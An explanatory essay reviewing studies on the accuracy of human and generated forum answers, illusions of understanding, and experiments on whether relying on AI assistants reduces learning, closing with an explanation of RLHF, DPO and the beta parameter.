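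### How good are human answers?

Kabir and colleagues used accepted human answers as a reference, so their study does not show how often those answers were wrong. Other research suggests that human answers are wrong fairly often. *Can ChatGPT replace StackOverflow?* (2023) cites one study in which most code examples in Stack Overflow answers would not compile, and another in which 31 percent misused a library's functions in ways that could cause unexpected behaviour. Failure to compile does not always mean that an example is wrong, because people often post a few lines to illustrate a point and expect the reader to supply the rest.

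Acceptance is also an unreliable sign of quality. In *Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering* (2026), evaluators read short questions with two answers each and picked the better answer. Their choice matched the accepted answer 66 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. The askers may sometimes have known better, since they could try the answers in their own projects. But if the accepted answer is often not the better one, a model's failure to reproduce it, as in the study of hardware questions, is weak evidence of a mistake.

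Human answers also go out of date. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow*, searched for comments containing words such as "deprecated" or "outdated" and found 52,177 answers that readers had apparently flagged. In a hand-checked sample, about three quarters of the flags were right. Users had updated only 20.5 percent of the obsolete answers. The usual cause was a change in a programming language or library, a familiar problem in machine learning.

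Readers had flagged 58.4 percent of the answers within a day of posting, so these were probably obsolete from the start. The share may be lower among all obsolete answers, because readers pay more attention to a new answer than to one that stops working years later. For the same reason, the 52,177 flagged answers, about 0.2 percent of the site's total at the time, are probably only a small fraction of the obsolete ones.

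Some human answers also contain only code, but it is unclear how common these are. A reader can at least comment to ask the writer for a reason, though on a nearly inactive forum the writer may never reply.

### What changes when most answers are correct?

Higher accuracy protects readers from errors even if it makes them careless. If 52 percent of generated answers are wrong and readers miss 39 percent of the errors, they accept about 20 wrong answers in every 100. If only 5 percent were wrong, they would accept about two, or five if they stopped checking altogether.

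The lower error rate also weakens the case for banning generated answers because of their errors. A volunteer testing random answers would once have found an error in every second one, but would now find one in about every 20. Moderators could reasonably spend that time on something else. The case for a ban remains stronger on forums about new tools, where models are more likely to be wrong and few readers know enough to correct them.

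Correct answers may still fail to explain. In the study of Java questions, Kabir, Hassan and colleagues had developers judge correctness, readability and informativeness separately. ChatGPT did especially well on questions about the differences between concepts, which call for more explanation than code. But the researchers' own test of informativeness was whether an answer illustrated its explanation with code, so a high rating would not mean the answer gave a reason.

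*LLM-Generated Tips Rival Expert-Created Tips in Helping Students Answer Quantum-Computing Questions* (2024) reports a small test in which participants rated tips by a model and tips by an expert about equally correct. They thought the model's tips did more to direct students to the relevant concepts, but were also more likely to give the answer away.

*Writing Better Software Explanations* (2026) cites a study in which people often preferred a model's explanations to experts' because the model's were more concise, and another in which people liked the clarity and tone of generated explanations that were sometimes irrelevant or wrong. In a separate comparison of 2,000 pairs of answers, Kabir and colleagues found that ChatGPT used causal words such as "because" 24 percent more often than human writers did. This made its answers sound more explanatory, whether or not the reasons they gave were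 true.

These studies record what people thought of an explanation or which words it contained. To find out whether an answer explains the problem, researchers would have to have people read it, then change the problem and ask them to predict the result.

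## Why can a fluent answer leave readers overrating their understanding?

People often believe they understand how something works until they try to explain it. They also tend to feel they have learned more from a confident, polished presentation than from a hesitant one, even when they score the same on a test. A fluent forum answer could produce both mistakes, because it is easy to read and gives readers little reason to explain anything themselves. The strength of these effects varies considerably between studies, and most of the experiments used household devices and lectures, not answers from language models.

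### The illusion of explanatory depth

In 2002, the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil taught people to rate their understanding on a seven-point scale, using examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. The participants rated how well they understood 48 things, such as zippers and can openers, then explained step by step how four of them work. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) reports that people rated their understanding lower after writing the explanations than before. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. In two of their studies, the effect was about half a standard deviation (Cohen's d = 0.49), where the standard deviation measures how much ratings vary from person to person.

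The effect was larger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. One likely reason is that people know when they have finished a recipe, but an explanation has no obvious end. People may also confuse knowing how to use something with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks "How does this work?" while pairing a phone with a Bluetooth speaker, and who wants instructions rather than an account of short-range radio waves.

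Many forum answers are instructions too. A learner who knows which command puts a PyTorch network into evaluation mode can easily mistake that for knowing what the command changes. Technical training may not help much. Gaviria and Corredor cite research in which graduates overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own field, such as object-oriented programming, but not everyday topics such as Wi-Fi.

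Recent experiments have found smaller effects. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, had online participants rate six things, explain one of them, and then rate all six again. In two of their three experiments, a control group copied out a description of a bedroom instead of explaining anything. These are the average ratings on the seven-point scale:

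| | Before | After | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mechanical devices only** | | | |
| The device they explained | 3.47 | 3.11 | 0.36 |
| The other devices | 3.47 | 3.03 | 0.44 |
| Control group | 3.56 | 3.37 | 0.19 |
| **Devices, natural events and economic policy** | | | |
| The topic they explained | 4.07 | 3.86 | 0.21 |
| The other topics | 4.01 | 3.59 | 0.42 |
| Control group | 4.10 | 3.95 | 0.15 |

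In the first of these experiments, people who explained nothing showed about half the drop found for the explained device. In the second, they showed most of the drop found for the explained topic. That leaves an effect of 0.17 points in one experiment and 0.06 in the other. Earlier studies had usually found no drop in their control groups, so the small effect may partly reflect how Meyers and colleagues set up the task.

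Participants who explained one thing also became less sure about unrelated things they had not explained. This is harder to fit with the usual account, in which explaining a zipper makes a person notice gaps in what they know about zippers. The participants may have become more modest in general without discovering any particular gap.

A lower second rating also doesn't prove that the first was too high. *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees* (Körner, Schütz and Petersen, 2024) reports three studies with 607 participants, in which five trained judges rated people's explanations on the same scale the participants used. In the second study, participants rated their understanding of zippers and toilets at 3.38 before explaining and 3.13 afterwards. The judges rated the explanations at about 3.5, so by that standard the participants' first ratings were about right and their second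 were too low. In the first study, the judges' ratings matched the initial self-ratings in one group and were about half a point lower in another, whose members had just imagined being in a position of power.

Even people who notice a gap in their understanding may not act on it. A 2013 study reported that people took more moderate political positions after trying to explain how a policy would work. Crawford and Ruscio (2021), in *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, repeated its experiments with samples of 306, 405 and 343 people. Participants again lowered their ratings of their understanding, but their positions stayed as extreme as before. A learner who finds that they can't explain dropout may likewise keep using it the same way.

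### Processing fluency

Processing fluency is how easily a person takes in information. People use it as a clue to how well they have learned something, and it can mislead them. In a typical experiment, participants study words in large or small print and predict which ones they will remember. They expect to remember more of the large words, although print size has little effect on what they recall, according to *The contribution of metamemory beliefs to the font size effect*.

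Ease of reading may not be the main reason for that result. In *Perceptual Fluency Affects Judgments of Learning Non-analytically and Analytically*, how quickly people responded to the words explained only 6 percent of the print-size effect in one experiment and 18 percent in another. Some participants may simply have believed that large print is memorable. However, response time may be a poor measure of how easy the words felt.

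Experiments that vary print size are a weak guide to how people study in practice. Improve with Metacognition's *Does Processing Fluency Really Matter for Metacognition in Actual Learning Situations?* (2016) calls the claim that such contrived effects harm real study "unfounded and unlikely" and recommends testing more realistic differences, such as how well a teacher speaks.

Witherby and Carpenter (2022), in *The Impact of Lecture Fluency and Technology Fluency on Students' Online Learning*, tested the effect of fluency using a 22-minute lecture on signal detection theory, which deals with telling real signals from noise. One group of students heard an instructor speak smoothly and confidently. The other saw the same slides and heard the same instructor read the same script with awkward pauses, frequent "ums" and occasional stumbles. All the students then predicted their scores, rated the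 lecture and took a 20-question test.

Students who heard the smooth version thought they had learned more and rated the instructor as more effective, but they did no better on the test. The first experiment had 52 students in one group and 60 in the other, enough to reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more in test scores, so it may have missed a small benefit. In a second experiment, the smooth version again showed no benefit, and poor picture quality changed neither learning nor the students' impressions of it.

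Toftness, Carpenter and colleagues found the same pattern in *Instructor fluency leads to higher confidence in learning, but not better learning*. But in an earlier study that used the same signal detection lecture, *The effect of instructor fluency on students' perceptions of instructors* (Carpenter, Mickes and colleagues, 2016), students who heard the fluent instructor were not more confident overall. Fluent delivery therefore often, but not always, makes students feel they have learned more.

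These experiments kept the content the same and changed only the delivery. Forum answers differ in both, so a reader who prefers a fluent answer to a terse one may be responding to a real difference in what the answers explain. The lecture results suggest only that a learner's feeling of having learned a lot is poor evidence that they did.

Delivery can also make a good answer seem worse than it is. Witherby and Carpenter describe an experiment in which students heard a lecture from either a native English speaker or a non-native speaker with an accent. The students learned equally well from both speakers but rated the native speaker as the better teacher. Readers may similarly underrate a correct explanation written in clumsy English.

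### Self-explanation

Explaining something can expose gaps in people's understanding and also help them learn. Meyers and colleagues cite several studies in which people who explained a topic learned more than those who used other methods, such as reading the material twice. In another experiment they cite, participants who explained why an item might belong to a category were more likely to discover the subtle rule for membership than those who carefully described the item. Explaining seems to help because it makes people look for a pattern that applies beyond the case in front of them.

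For example, a learner reads that software with a dropout rate of p multiplies the output of the remaining units by 1/(1 − p). The sentence is easy to accept without explaining it. A learner who does try to explain it might start with a rate of 0.8, which leaves one unit in five switched on. Multiplying by five restores the average signal. Without that step, the next layer would receive about five times as much signal in evaluation, when every unit is on, as it did in training. The learner can then predict something the original sentence did not mention, that a program missing this step may train normally but do badly when tested.

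A fluent answer may discourage readers from working out steps for themselves because it seems complete. A terse answer leaves gaps. Some readers will work out the missing steps, while others will give up or get them wrong. Which group is larger probably depends on how much the readers already know.

### Explanations from AI systems

The closest evidence on AI comes from research on explainable AI, which tries to show people why a system made a particular decision. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), participants looked at charts explaining an AI's decisions, with and without an explanation written by a language model. The written explanations raised participants' ratings of their own understanding by 0.35 and their trust in the AI by 0.26 on the study's scales. The analysis suggests that people trusted the AI more partly because they felt they understood it.

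Those participants may have understood more, but showing this would take a test of prediction. Chromik and colleagues ran such a test. As *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) summarises it, users felt they understood a system after seeing its explanations, but did poorly when they had to predict its decisions in new cases. *Irresponsible Counselors* also argues that language models produce the same illusion when they arrange reasons in a neat chain, and that users then see less need to check elsewhere. This argument is plausible, but it is not an experimental result.

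Explanations can also make people overrate the system itself. *The Illusion of Competence* (2024) describes two experiments with programs that answer questions about pictures. The researchers created a known weakness by giving the programs images without colour. Participants who saw written explanations rated the programs' limited abilities higher than participants who saw none did. The explanations came from systems older and much weaker than current chatbots, so the size of the effect could be quite different today.

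These studies compared having an explanation with not having one. They did not vary an answer's length or confidence while keeping its content the same, so they can't show whether length and tone raise trust by themselves. Programmers told Kabir and colleagues that thorough, readable answers had persuaded them to accept wrong solutions, which suggests that length and tone do raise trust, but interviews with 12 people are weak evidence.

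Easy access to answers might add to the problem. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people come to feel they know whatever they can quickly get from a search engine or an AI, and predicts that such illusions will grow as access becomes easier. The essay does not test this prediction. Trials that examine learners after they use a chatbot provide more direct evidence.

### What helpfulness ratings measure

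A reader can find a forum answer helpful without understanding the problem any better. In the 91-person experiment on code comments by Figl and colleagues, every snippet worked, and the snippets for each question did almost the same thing. The average helpfulness ratings, out of 7, still depended heavily on the comments:

| | No comments | Comments beside the code | Blocks of comments |
|---|---|---|---|
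| Novices | 4.07 | 4.70 | 5.60 |
| More experienced programmers | 4.39 | 5.10 | 5.48 |

Novices rated code with blocks of comments about one and a half points higher than code without comments. This difference is much larger than any drop in the zipper experiments.

Some comments explained very little. In a program that asked the user to guess a number, several comments restated the next line of code in English, for example by saying that it would pick a random number. Another said that the program had to convert the guess to an integer "to perform mathematical operations". It would have been more useful to explain that Python reads the guess as text, which never equals a number, so without the conversion the program's main test would treat even a correct guess as wrong. A participant could find the comment helpful and still not know this.

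Figl and colleagues recommend comprehension tests for future work, and cite studies that did measure understanding or performance. In one, people thought code in an "expert" style was more elegant but did not necessarily find it easier to understand. In another, from 2020, people performed better with human-written summaries of code than with machine-written ones, though the programs used predate ChatGPT. In a third, relevant comments helped people solve problems faster. So good comments probably help, but a high rating does not show how much a reader learned from them.

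### What votes reward

Votes and acceptance have the same weakness as helpfulness ratings, because people can upvote and accept an answer before anyone has to apply it to a different problem. The benefit of an explanation may come months later, when the reader's code changes and the original fix no longer works.

Suppose 200 people try each of two answers, only one of which is explanatory. Both fixes work for everyone, and one reader in ten upvotes, so each answer gets 20 votes. Later, 20 readers of each answer need to adapt the fix to a new situation. Fifteen succeed with the explanatory answer and five with the other. If one in ten of the successful readers comes back to vote, the explanatory answer gains an average of one more vote than the other. It helped three times as many people with a new problem, but its score is only about 5 percent higher.

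Programmers say they want explanations. When Figl and colleagues asked participants to rate the importance of different parts of an answer from 0 to 100, the explanatory text scored highest among the elements in the experiment, at about 70. When participants rated the elements of the real site, the writer's reputation came last, at about 21. Voters with these preferences should somewhat favour answers that explain, but they have to recognise an explanation first, and fluency can make that harder.

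Voters may also miss much of what is on the page. Figl and colleagues cite a small exploratory study in which novice software engineers paid attention to only 27 percent of the code and 15 to 21 percent of the text in a Stack Overflow post. Another study they cite found that once an asker had accepted an answer, other users tended to vote for it over alternatives that had previously scored as well or better. Some later votes for an accepted answer may therefore repeat the asker's judgement.

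This was already true when people wrote all the answers. Votes helped readers find fixes that worked, but they never selected strongly for explanations. Language models added many more answers with the qualities readers notice first.

### The case for fluent answers

Fluent writing can also help learners. A beginner may not be able to follow an expert's one-line reply, and someone who reads English slowly may need shorter sentences or a definition of each term. The more effort readers put into decoding a sentence, the less they have left for thinking about the mechanism. Novices' strong preference for blocks of comments may reflect a need as well as a liking for polish.

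The lecture experiments may understate this benefit because they compare what students learn after receiving the whole lecture, while a forum reader can close the page. Witherby and Carpenter cite studies in which hesitant instructors reduced students' interest and motivation. They expected students at home, surrounded by distractions, to learn less from the hesitant lecture, but those students didn't. However, the students were earning course credit and knew that a test would follow, so they had a reason to keep listening that a forum reader lacks.

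The students who heard the awkward lecture scored no better than the others, so a writer has no reason to make an explanation difficult. The effort that helps learners is working out why something happens, and a writer can ask them to do that in a clear answer. For example, a writer could explain how dropout works in plain English, then ask the learner to predict, before running the test, what training accuracy will be with dropout switched off.

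## Do people who rely on machine answers learn less?

People who have a model do a task for them tend to learn less than people who do it themselves. Those who ask a model for explanations and then do the work often learn as much as people without AI, and sometimes more. This pattern appears in experiments on programming, mathematics and essay writing. However, participants usually chose how to use the model, so part of the difference in learning may come from differences between the participants themselves. Nearly all the experiments also tested chat answers, which differ from forum answers in important ways.

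### The Trio experiment

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 developers to learn Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Trio is for asynchronous programming, in which a program runs one job while another waits for something, such as a file download. All the developers could use written instructions and web search. A randomly chosen half also had a chat assistant, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that had access to their code and could write a complete solution on request.

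The developers had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs. One printed a message every second while other functions ran, and the other fetched records and handled missing ones. They then took a 27-point quiz without AI. Its 14 questions covered concepts, reading code and finding bugs.

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average. Shen and Tamkin call this a 17 percent difference, although 4.15 is about 15 percent of 27 points. Cohen's d, the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, was 0.738 (p = 0.010). If the scores follow a bell curve, the average member of the AI group did worse than about 77 percent of the control group.

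The AI group was not significantly faster (p = 0.391), partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The assistant did help people finish, as all 26 people who had it completed both programs, while 4 of the 26 in the control group ran out of time. The control group learned more even though some of its members did not finish.

Shen and Tamkin think the control group learned by fixing errors. The median control participant met three errors, compared with one in the AI group, and the largest gap in quiz scores was on debugging questions. Some of the errors involved ideas that the quiz tested. For example, calling an asynchronous function in Python creates a coroutine, an object that runs only when the program awaits it. A developer who forgets the word "await" gets a warning that the coroutine was never awaited, and has to work out what that means. Shen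 and Tamkin's explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not vary the number of errors separately from access to AI.

The AI group also rated its own learning lower than the control group rated theirs. Some participants wrote that they had been "lazy" or still had gaps in their understanding. People can therefore learn less from a machine answer and be aware of it.

### Six ways of using the assistant

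Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the 26 people in the AI group into six patterns:

| Pattern | People | What they did | Quiz score | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation, then comprehension | 2 | Had the assistant write code, then asked about it | 86% | 24 |
| Hybrid code and explanation | 3 | Asked for code and explanations together | 68% | 24 |
| Conceptual inquiry | 7 | Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 65% | 22 |
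| Delegation | 4 | Had the assistant write all the code | 39% | 19.5 |
| Progressive reliance | 4 | Asked questions at first, then delegated | 35% | 22 |
| Iterative debugging | 4 | Repeatedly had the assistant check or fix code | 24% | 31 |

These scores imply an average of about 51 percent for the AI group, and so about 66 percent for the control group, which had no assistant. People who asked only about concepts, or asked for code and explanations together, scored about the same as the control group. Only the first pattern had a clearly higher score, and just two people followed it.

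The participants chose their own patterns, so the table does not show that the patterns caused the scores. Suppose developers who already understand asynchronous programming would score 70 percent however they used the assistant, and other developers would score 35 percent. If the experienced developers ask about concepts because they can write the code themselves, and the others delegate because they can't, scores for the two patterns will differ by 35 points even if neither pattern has any effect. The iterative debugging group, which was slowest and scored lowest, may have been struggling before asking for help.

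Typing out the assistant's code by hand did not seem to help people learn more than pasting it. The nine people who typed the code took about as long as the control group, but scored no better on the quiz than the nine who pasted it.

### Weaknesses of the Trio experiment

With 26 people in each group, the 95 percent confidence interval for d runs from roughly 0.2 to 1.3, so the true loss could be small or very large. The groups also differed slightly at the start. Six people in the control group had a perfect score on an earlier test of asynchronous programming, compared with three in the AI group, but the AI group was faster on a warm-up exercise. Adjusting for warm-up time barely changed the result.

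The session lasted about an hour and covered one library, and the quiz came immediately afterwards. The researchers told participants to finish as fast as they could and paid them a flat $150, so they had little reason to learn Trio well. Someone who needed the library for a job might have asked for more explanations, though developers with deadlines also have reasons to hurry.

The experiment used GPT-4o, which is much weaker than the models of late 2026. Shen and Tamkin expect newer coding agents, which can do the whole task with little human involvement, to reduce learning more. But a better model could also give better explanations, and this experiment cannot show which effect would be larger.

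Unlike many experimenters, Shen and Tamkin registered their plans and marking scheme in advance and used screen recordings to check that people followed the rules. The check mattered because in an early pilot on another recruitment platform, 35 percent of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it. Stricter warnings in the next pilot reduced the figure only to 25 percent.

### Losses in other experiments

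*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. Some participants practised with a GPT-5-based assistant that had been given the solution to every problem. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems.

In the first experiment, on fractions, people who had used the assistant solved 57 percent of the final problems, and the control group solved 74 percent. But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three practice problems. This removed weak participants from the control group but not from the AI group, where the assistant could solve the problems for them. A repeat of the experiment avoided this by using a test taken before practice, and the gap shrank, with the AI group solving 71 percent and the control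 group 77 percent. In the third experiment, on reading comprehension, the AI group scored 76 percent and the control group 89 percent.

Some of this loss probably came from reduced effort. Participants could skip problems without penalty, and the AI group skipped more in all three experiments, though the difference was not significant in the repeat. If those participants would have solved every extra problem they skipped, skipping would explain about half of each gap. Most adults have also studied fractions at school, so these experiments tested how well people used a familiar skill more than whether they learned a new one.

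Bergh, Vassar and colleagues (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, analysed results from 55 computer science students who were beginners in the programming language C. The students completed three exercises using either ChatGPT or Google with its AI features turned off. The ChatGPT group scored 89 percent on the exercises and the Google group 69 percent. But on ten questions about the work afterwards, the ChatGPT group scored 41 percent and the Google group 53 percent.

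Some questions were about the students' own solutions, and one required them to recall a line of code they had submitted. In the ChatGPT group, 48 percent recalled a line accurately, compared with 85 percent in the Google group. Students who had not written the code themselves were bound to find this harder. The recall scores are therefore good evidence that the ChatGPT group remembered less of the work, but weaker evidence that they understood less about C.

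### Gains in other experiments

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite overall result. In a supervised experiment, 211 students at Middlebury College in the United States had up to 35 minutes to read about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Half were allowed to use AI and had ChatGPT accounts running GPT-4o. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, the students allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the control group, which averaged 56.3 percent. A week later they were 3.9 points ahead, but this difference was not significant at the 5 percent level (p = 0.068).

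Rule-breaking may have inflated the estimated gain on the first test. Students with access to AI were more likely to admit breaking the test's rules, and excluding everyone who admitted it roughly halves the gain. Nobody broke the rules on the second test.

AI can also help over a whole course. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports higher scores in classes that used AI in ways their instructors had designed. The students typically took supervised exams with pen and paper, so they could not have used AI to answer the questions.

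The table gives the results of these studies in standard deviations. A minus sign means that people who had used AI scored lower on a test they took without it.

| Study | Participants | Immediately afterwards | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 developers | −0.74 | Not tested |
| Bergh and colleagues | 55 students | −0.71 | −0.77 after 48 hours |
| Liu and colleagues, repeat on fractions | 585 adults | −0.20 | Not tested |
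| Liu and colleagues, reading | 168 adults | −0.42 | Not tested |
| Contractor and Reyes | 210 students | +0.28 | +0.21 after a week |
| *Instructor-designed AI* trial | Classes at 19 universities | Not tested | +0.32 on course exams |

Both programming experiments found large losses, but they were the smallest studies. Contractor and Reyes reviewed 14 other experiments that tested learners without AI and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations. Those experiments used many kinds of AI tool, including some that gave hints instead of solutions, so the average does not predict how an ordinary chatbot would affect a programmer's learning.

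### Delegation and explanation

How people used AI may explain much of the disagreement. In the repeat of the fractions experiment, 61 percent of the AI group said they had mainly used the assistant to get answers, and these people solved 65 percent of the final problems. People who had mainly asked for hints or clarification solved 76 percent, close to the control group's 77 percent. The groups had scored about equally on the test before practice, so initial skill is a less likely explanation, although that test had only three easy problems.

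Contractor and Reyes read their students' chats and found that 61 percent of those who used AI only collaborated with it, mostly by asking it to explain concepts. Another 27 percent also delegated some of the work to it, and 9 percent only delegated. A week later, students who had only collaborated scored 0.24 standard deviations above the control group, and those who had only delegated scored 0.24 below. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the second is based on about six students.

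Experiments can show cause and effect if the researchers, not the learners, decide how people use the model. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) summarises a trial in which Bastani and colleagues gave GPT-4 to high school students practising mathematics. Students with an ordinary version did 48 percent better in practice than students without AI, but 17 percent worse on a later exam. Students with a version that gave hints instead of solutions did even better in practice and showed no clear loss on the exam.

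According to Contractor and Reyes, this was one of six experiments in which researchers randomly steered learners towards different uses of the same tool. In four of the six, encouraging learners to do more of the thinking raised later scores by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. In another, a tutor designed to guide students taught them no more than ChatGPT did. In the sixth, written advice led students to paste fewer questions into the chatbot but did not improve their exam scores. The developers of a learning platform likewise report in *AI Cosmos* (2026) that guided exercises taught people more than other ways of using the same underlying model.

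These trials make it likely that delegation causes some of the loss. How much is uncertain because, as Fan points out, researchers can assign an interface but learners still decide how much thinking to do. A student given hints can read them passively until the solution is obvious, while a student given a complete solution can test every line.

The number of requests may therefore matter less than the work people do before making them. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) had 124 people solve logic puzzles by using five clues to put six objects in order. During practice, some participants could press a button that revealed the correct position of one object, for a small deduction in points. The researchers varied the deduction at random and gave a third group no button.

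Once the button was gone, all the groups were about equally accurate, but people who had been offered cheap help were slower, averaging 112 seconds per puzzle compared with 92 for people who had never had help. Participants who spent more of their practice time working alone before asking for help improved more, while the number of requests was unrelated to improvement after accounting for initial ability. Because people chose when to ask, only the comparison between the randomly assigned groups shows cause and effect. The button did not use a language model and gave partial answers without explaining them, so the experiment did not test the effect of explanations.

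### Time and incentives

AI can reduce learning by helping people finish sooner. In the experiment by Bergh and colleagues, the ChatGPT group spent an average of 16 minutes on the exercises, and the Google group spent 24. The ChatGPT group might have remembered as much as the Google group if they had spent the other eight minutes studying their code. Contractor and Reyes cite research on Chinese secondary school students in which the loss from AI was concentrated among those who finished their homework fastest. Students who used AI but took as long as other students scored the same.

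Contractor and Reyes largely removed this effect from their experiment. Both groups spent about 33 minutes learning, since students in the laboratory had little else to do. Their result shows that AI can help people learn more in a fixed period, but not that students learn more at home, where they can use the time they save for something else.

Total time cannot explain the Trio result, because the two groups took about equally long. The AI group spent less of that time writing code and more asking questions and reading the replies. The students in Contractor and Reyes's study also moved some of their time from writing to reading and searching, but their test scores rose, possibly because the two tests covered different things. A student could learn the facts about gene editing by reading, while the Trio quiz included debugging, which the AI group had mostly not had to do. If this is right,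 AI reduces people's practice at whatever part of the task it takes over and helps them with the parts they then spend more time on. No experiment here tested this directly.

Incentives also differed. Contractor and Reyes told students that their main task was to learn the topic, and gave them a lottery ticket for each correct test answer. The Trio participants were supposed to finish quickly and were paid the same however much they learned. Testing both instructions on the same programming task would show how much this matters.

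### Immediate and delayed tests

Delegation may look less harmful on an immediate test, before people have had time to forget. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, the students who only delegated scored 0.29 standard deviations above the control group on the first test but fell below it a week later. The change was larger for their essays, which were 1.5 standard deviations better than the control group's when written with AI but slightly worse when written without it a week later.

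The timing of the tests does not explain why some experiments found gains and others losses, since both have lasted for at least a short time. The ChatGPT group that Bergh and colleagues studied was 12 points behind immediately and 13 points behind after two days, so it remembered less from the start and did not forget noticeably faster. Fan cites an experiment with 120 people in which those who studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 points lower on a surprise test 45 days later. Neither Shen and Tamkin nor Liu and colleagues gave a delayed test, so the losses they found might have faded or grown.

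### Years of practice on Codeforces

Skills take much longer to develop than any of these laboratory sessions lasted. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete, from 2018 to 2025. Yao could not observe who used AI, so looked for signs of it in how users practised. Users whose practice looked more AI-like solved more problems on the first attempt, and made fewer attempts per problem and fewer quick corrections after a failure.

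Codeforces rates users on their contest results, much as chess organisations rate players. After ChatGPT's release, users with one standard deviation more of the AI-like pattern gained 18 fewer rating points, compared with an average gain of about 300. This applied only to users whom Yao had not linked to two international contests that ban AI. Among those who had reached the contests, the pattern had no clear relationship with rating gains. Among those who had started competing in the AI era and reached the university contest, a larger shift towards AI-like practice was associated with higher team scores, but the result was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055).

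Yao suggests that the contests' qualifying rounds screen out people who use AI instead of practicing, leaving those who use it alongside their own work. Fan presents the result as a difference between these two groups, but Yao inferred the groups from who reached the contests and did not observe how anyone used AI.

The signs of AI use are also uncertain. Practice did not change abruptly when ChatGPT appeared, and the newest users' advantage in first-attempt success was largest on fairly hard problems, where AI was less likely to supply a correct solution. A gradual change in how people practise could produce the same pattern. Codeforces also could not stop people using AI in its contests, so the ratings may not measure unaided skill. The study suggests that AI-like practice can accompany slower or faster progress, but it can't show that AI caused either.

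### From a chat to a fixed answer

These experiments resemble the private chats in which most people now get machine answers to programming questions, but they are a less reliable guide to forum answers. The Trio assistant had access to each developer's code and could answer follow-up questions, and all 12 people in the higher-scoring patterns asked it about concepts or for explanations. A forum reader gets a fixed text posted in reply to someone else's question. If the text doesn't explain the answer, the reader can ask in a comment, but a person who pasted it from a chatbot may not be able to explain it either.

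A fixed answer also makes it harder to delegate the whole problem. Participants in the fractions experiments could type "answer?" and receive the solution to the exact problem they were working on. A forum reader usually has to adapt an answer to different code, and may have to understand it to do so. If the code works unchanged, the reader loses that benefit. Developers in the Trio study who typed out the assistant's code scored no better than those who pasted it, which suggests that working with code teaches little unless it makes people think.

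The control groups in both programming experiments could use web search, which often leads to forum threads, and they scored higher on the tests. They could also read documentation or work without searching, and the results do not separate the effects of these from the effect of reading threads. The experiments therefore do not show that forum answers teach people more than model answers do.

Yao describes two other studies that compared models with web search. In one, students who used ChatGPT for research reported about 35 percent less of the mental effort that builds understanding, and produced worse work. In the other, people who learned from a model's summaries gained shallower knowledge than those who searched the web. Both studies compared a model's synthesis with a collection of web pages, but a forum reader may rely on a single answer.

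None of these experiments gave one group a human forum answer and another group a generated answer to the same question. A suitable test would use answers written in advance, like the GPT-4 explanations in a mathematics experiment that Contractor and Reyes cite. For a forum, researchers could take the question about dropout and randomly show each reader a human or generated answer, with or without an explanation of the mechanism. They could then ask readers to predict training accuracy at a different dropout rate, that day and a week later. This would separate the effect of who wrote the answer from the effect of including an explanation.

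The test would need far more people than the Trio experiment. With 26 readers of each answer, researchers would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations. They would need about 400 per answer to have the same chance of detecting a difference of 0.2, the size of the loss in the repeat of the fractions experiment.

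## Does this affect how practitioners understand alignment techniques?

No study appears to have tested whether generated answers weaken practitioners' understanding of alignment techniques. The argument that they do relies on evidence from other subjects, such as the programming trials in which people who delegated work to a model tended to learn less. Surveys have measured AI researchers' familiarity with some ideas in AI safety, but not their understanding of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The setting called beta, which users of RLHF need to understand, illustrates how a poor explanation could affect their work.

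### How RLHF and DPO work

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual RLHF procedure. Developers start with a language model already trained on examples of good answers. The model writes two answers to the same question, and a person picks the better one. The developers use many such choices to train a second network, the reward model, to give higher scores to the answers people pick. They usually assume that how often people pick one answer over another depends only on the gap between the two scores. If one answer scores 1 point higher, people should pick it about 73 percent of the time, which is 1/(1 + e⁻¹).

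The developers then train the language model to write answers with high scores. If they used the score alone, the model could drift towards strange text that the reward model happens to overrate. They therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and try to maximise

average reward − β × distance from the starting model.

Beta (β) is the weight of the penalty. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To calculate it, one divides the trained model's probability for each answer by the starting model's, takes the logarithm, and averages over the answers that the trained model gives.

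Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, has the same objective but uses no separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It treats β times the logarithm of that ratio as the answer's reward. Training widens the gap in reward between the preferred and rejected answers in each pair. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a free online textbook, writes that people often misunderstand this because DPO seems to train the language model directly, when it is also fitting a reward model.

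### What does beta do?

A learner who asks on a forum what beta does might be told that it "balances alignment and performance". The reply is fluent and hard to call false, but the learner can't tell from it whether to raise or lower beta. "Alignment" might mean matching people's preferences, which calls for a small beta, or staying close to a well-behaved starting model, which calls for a large one.

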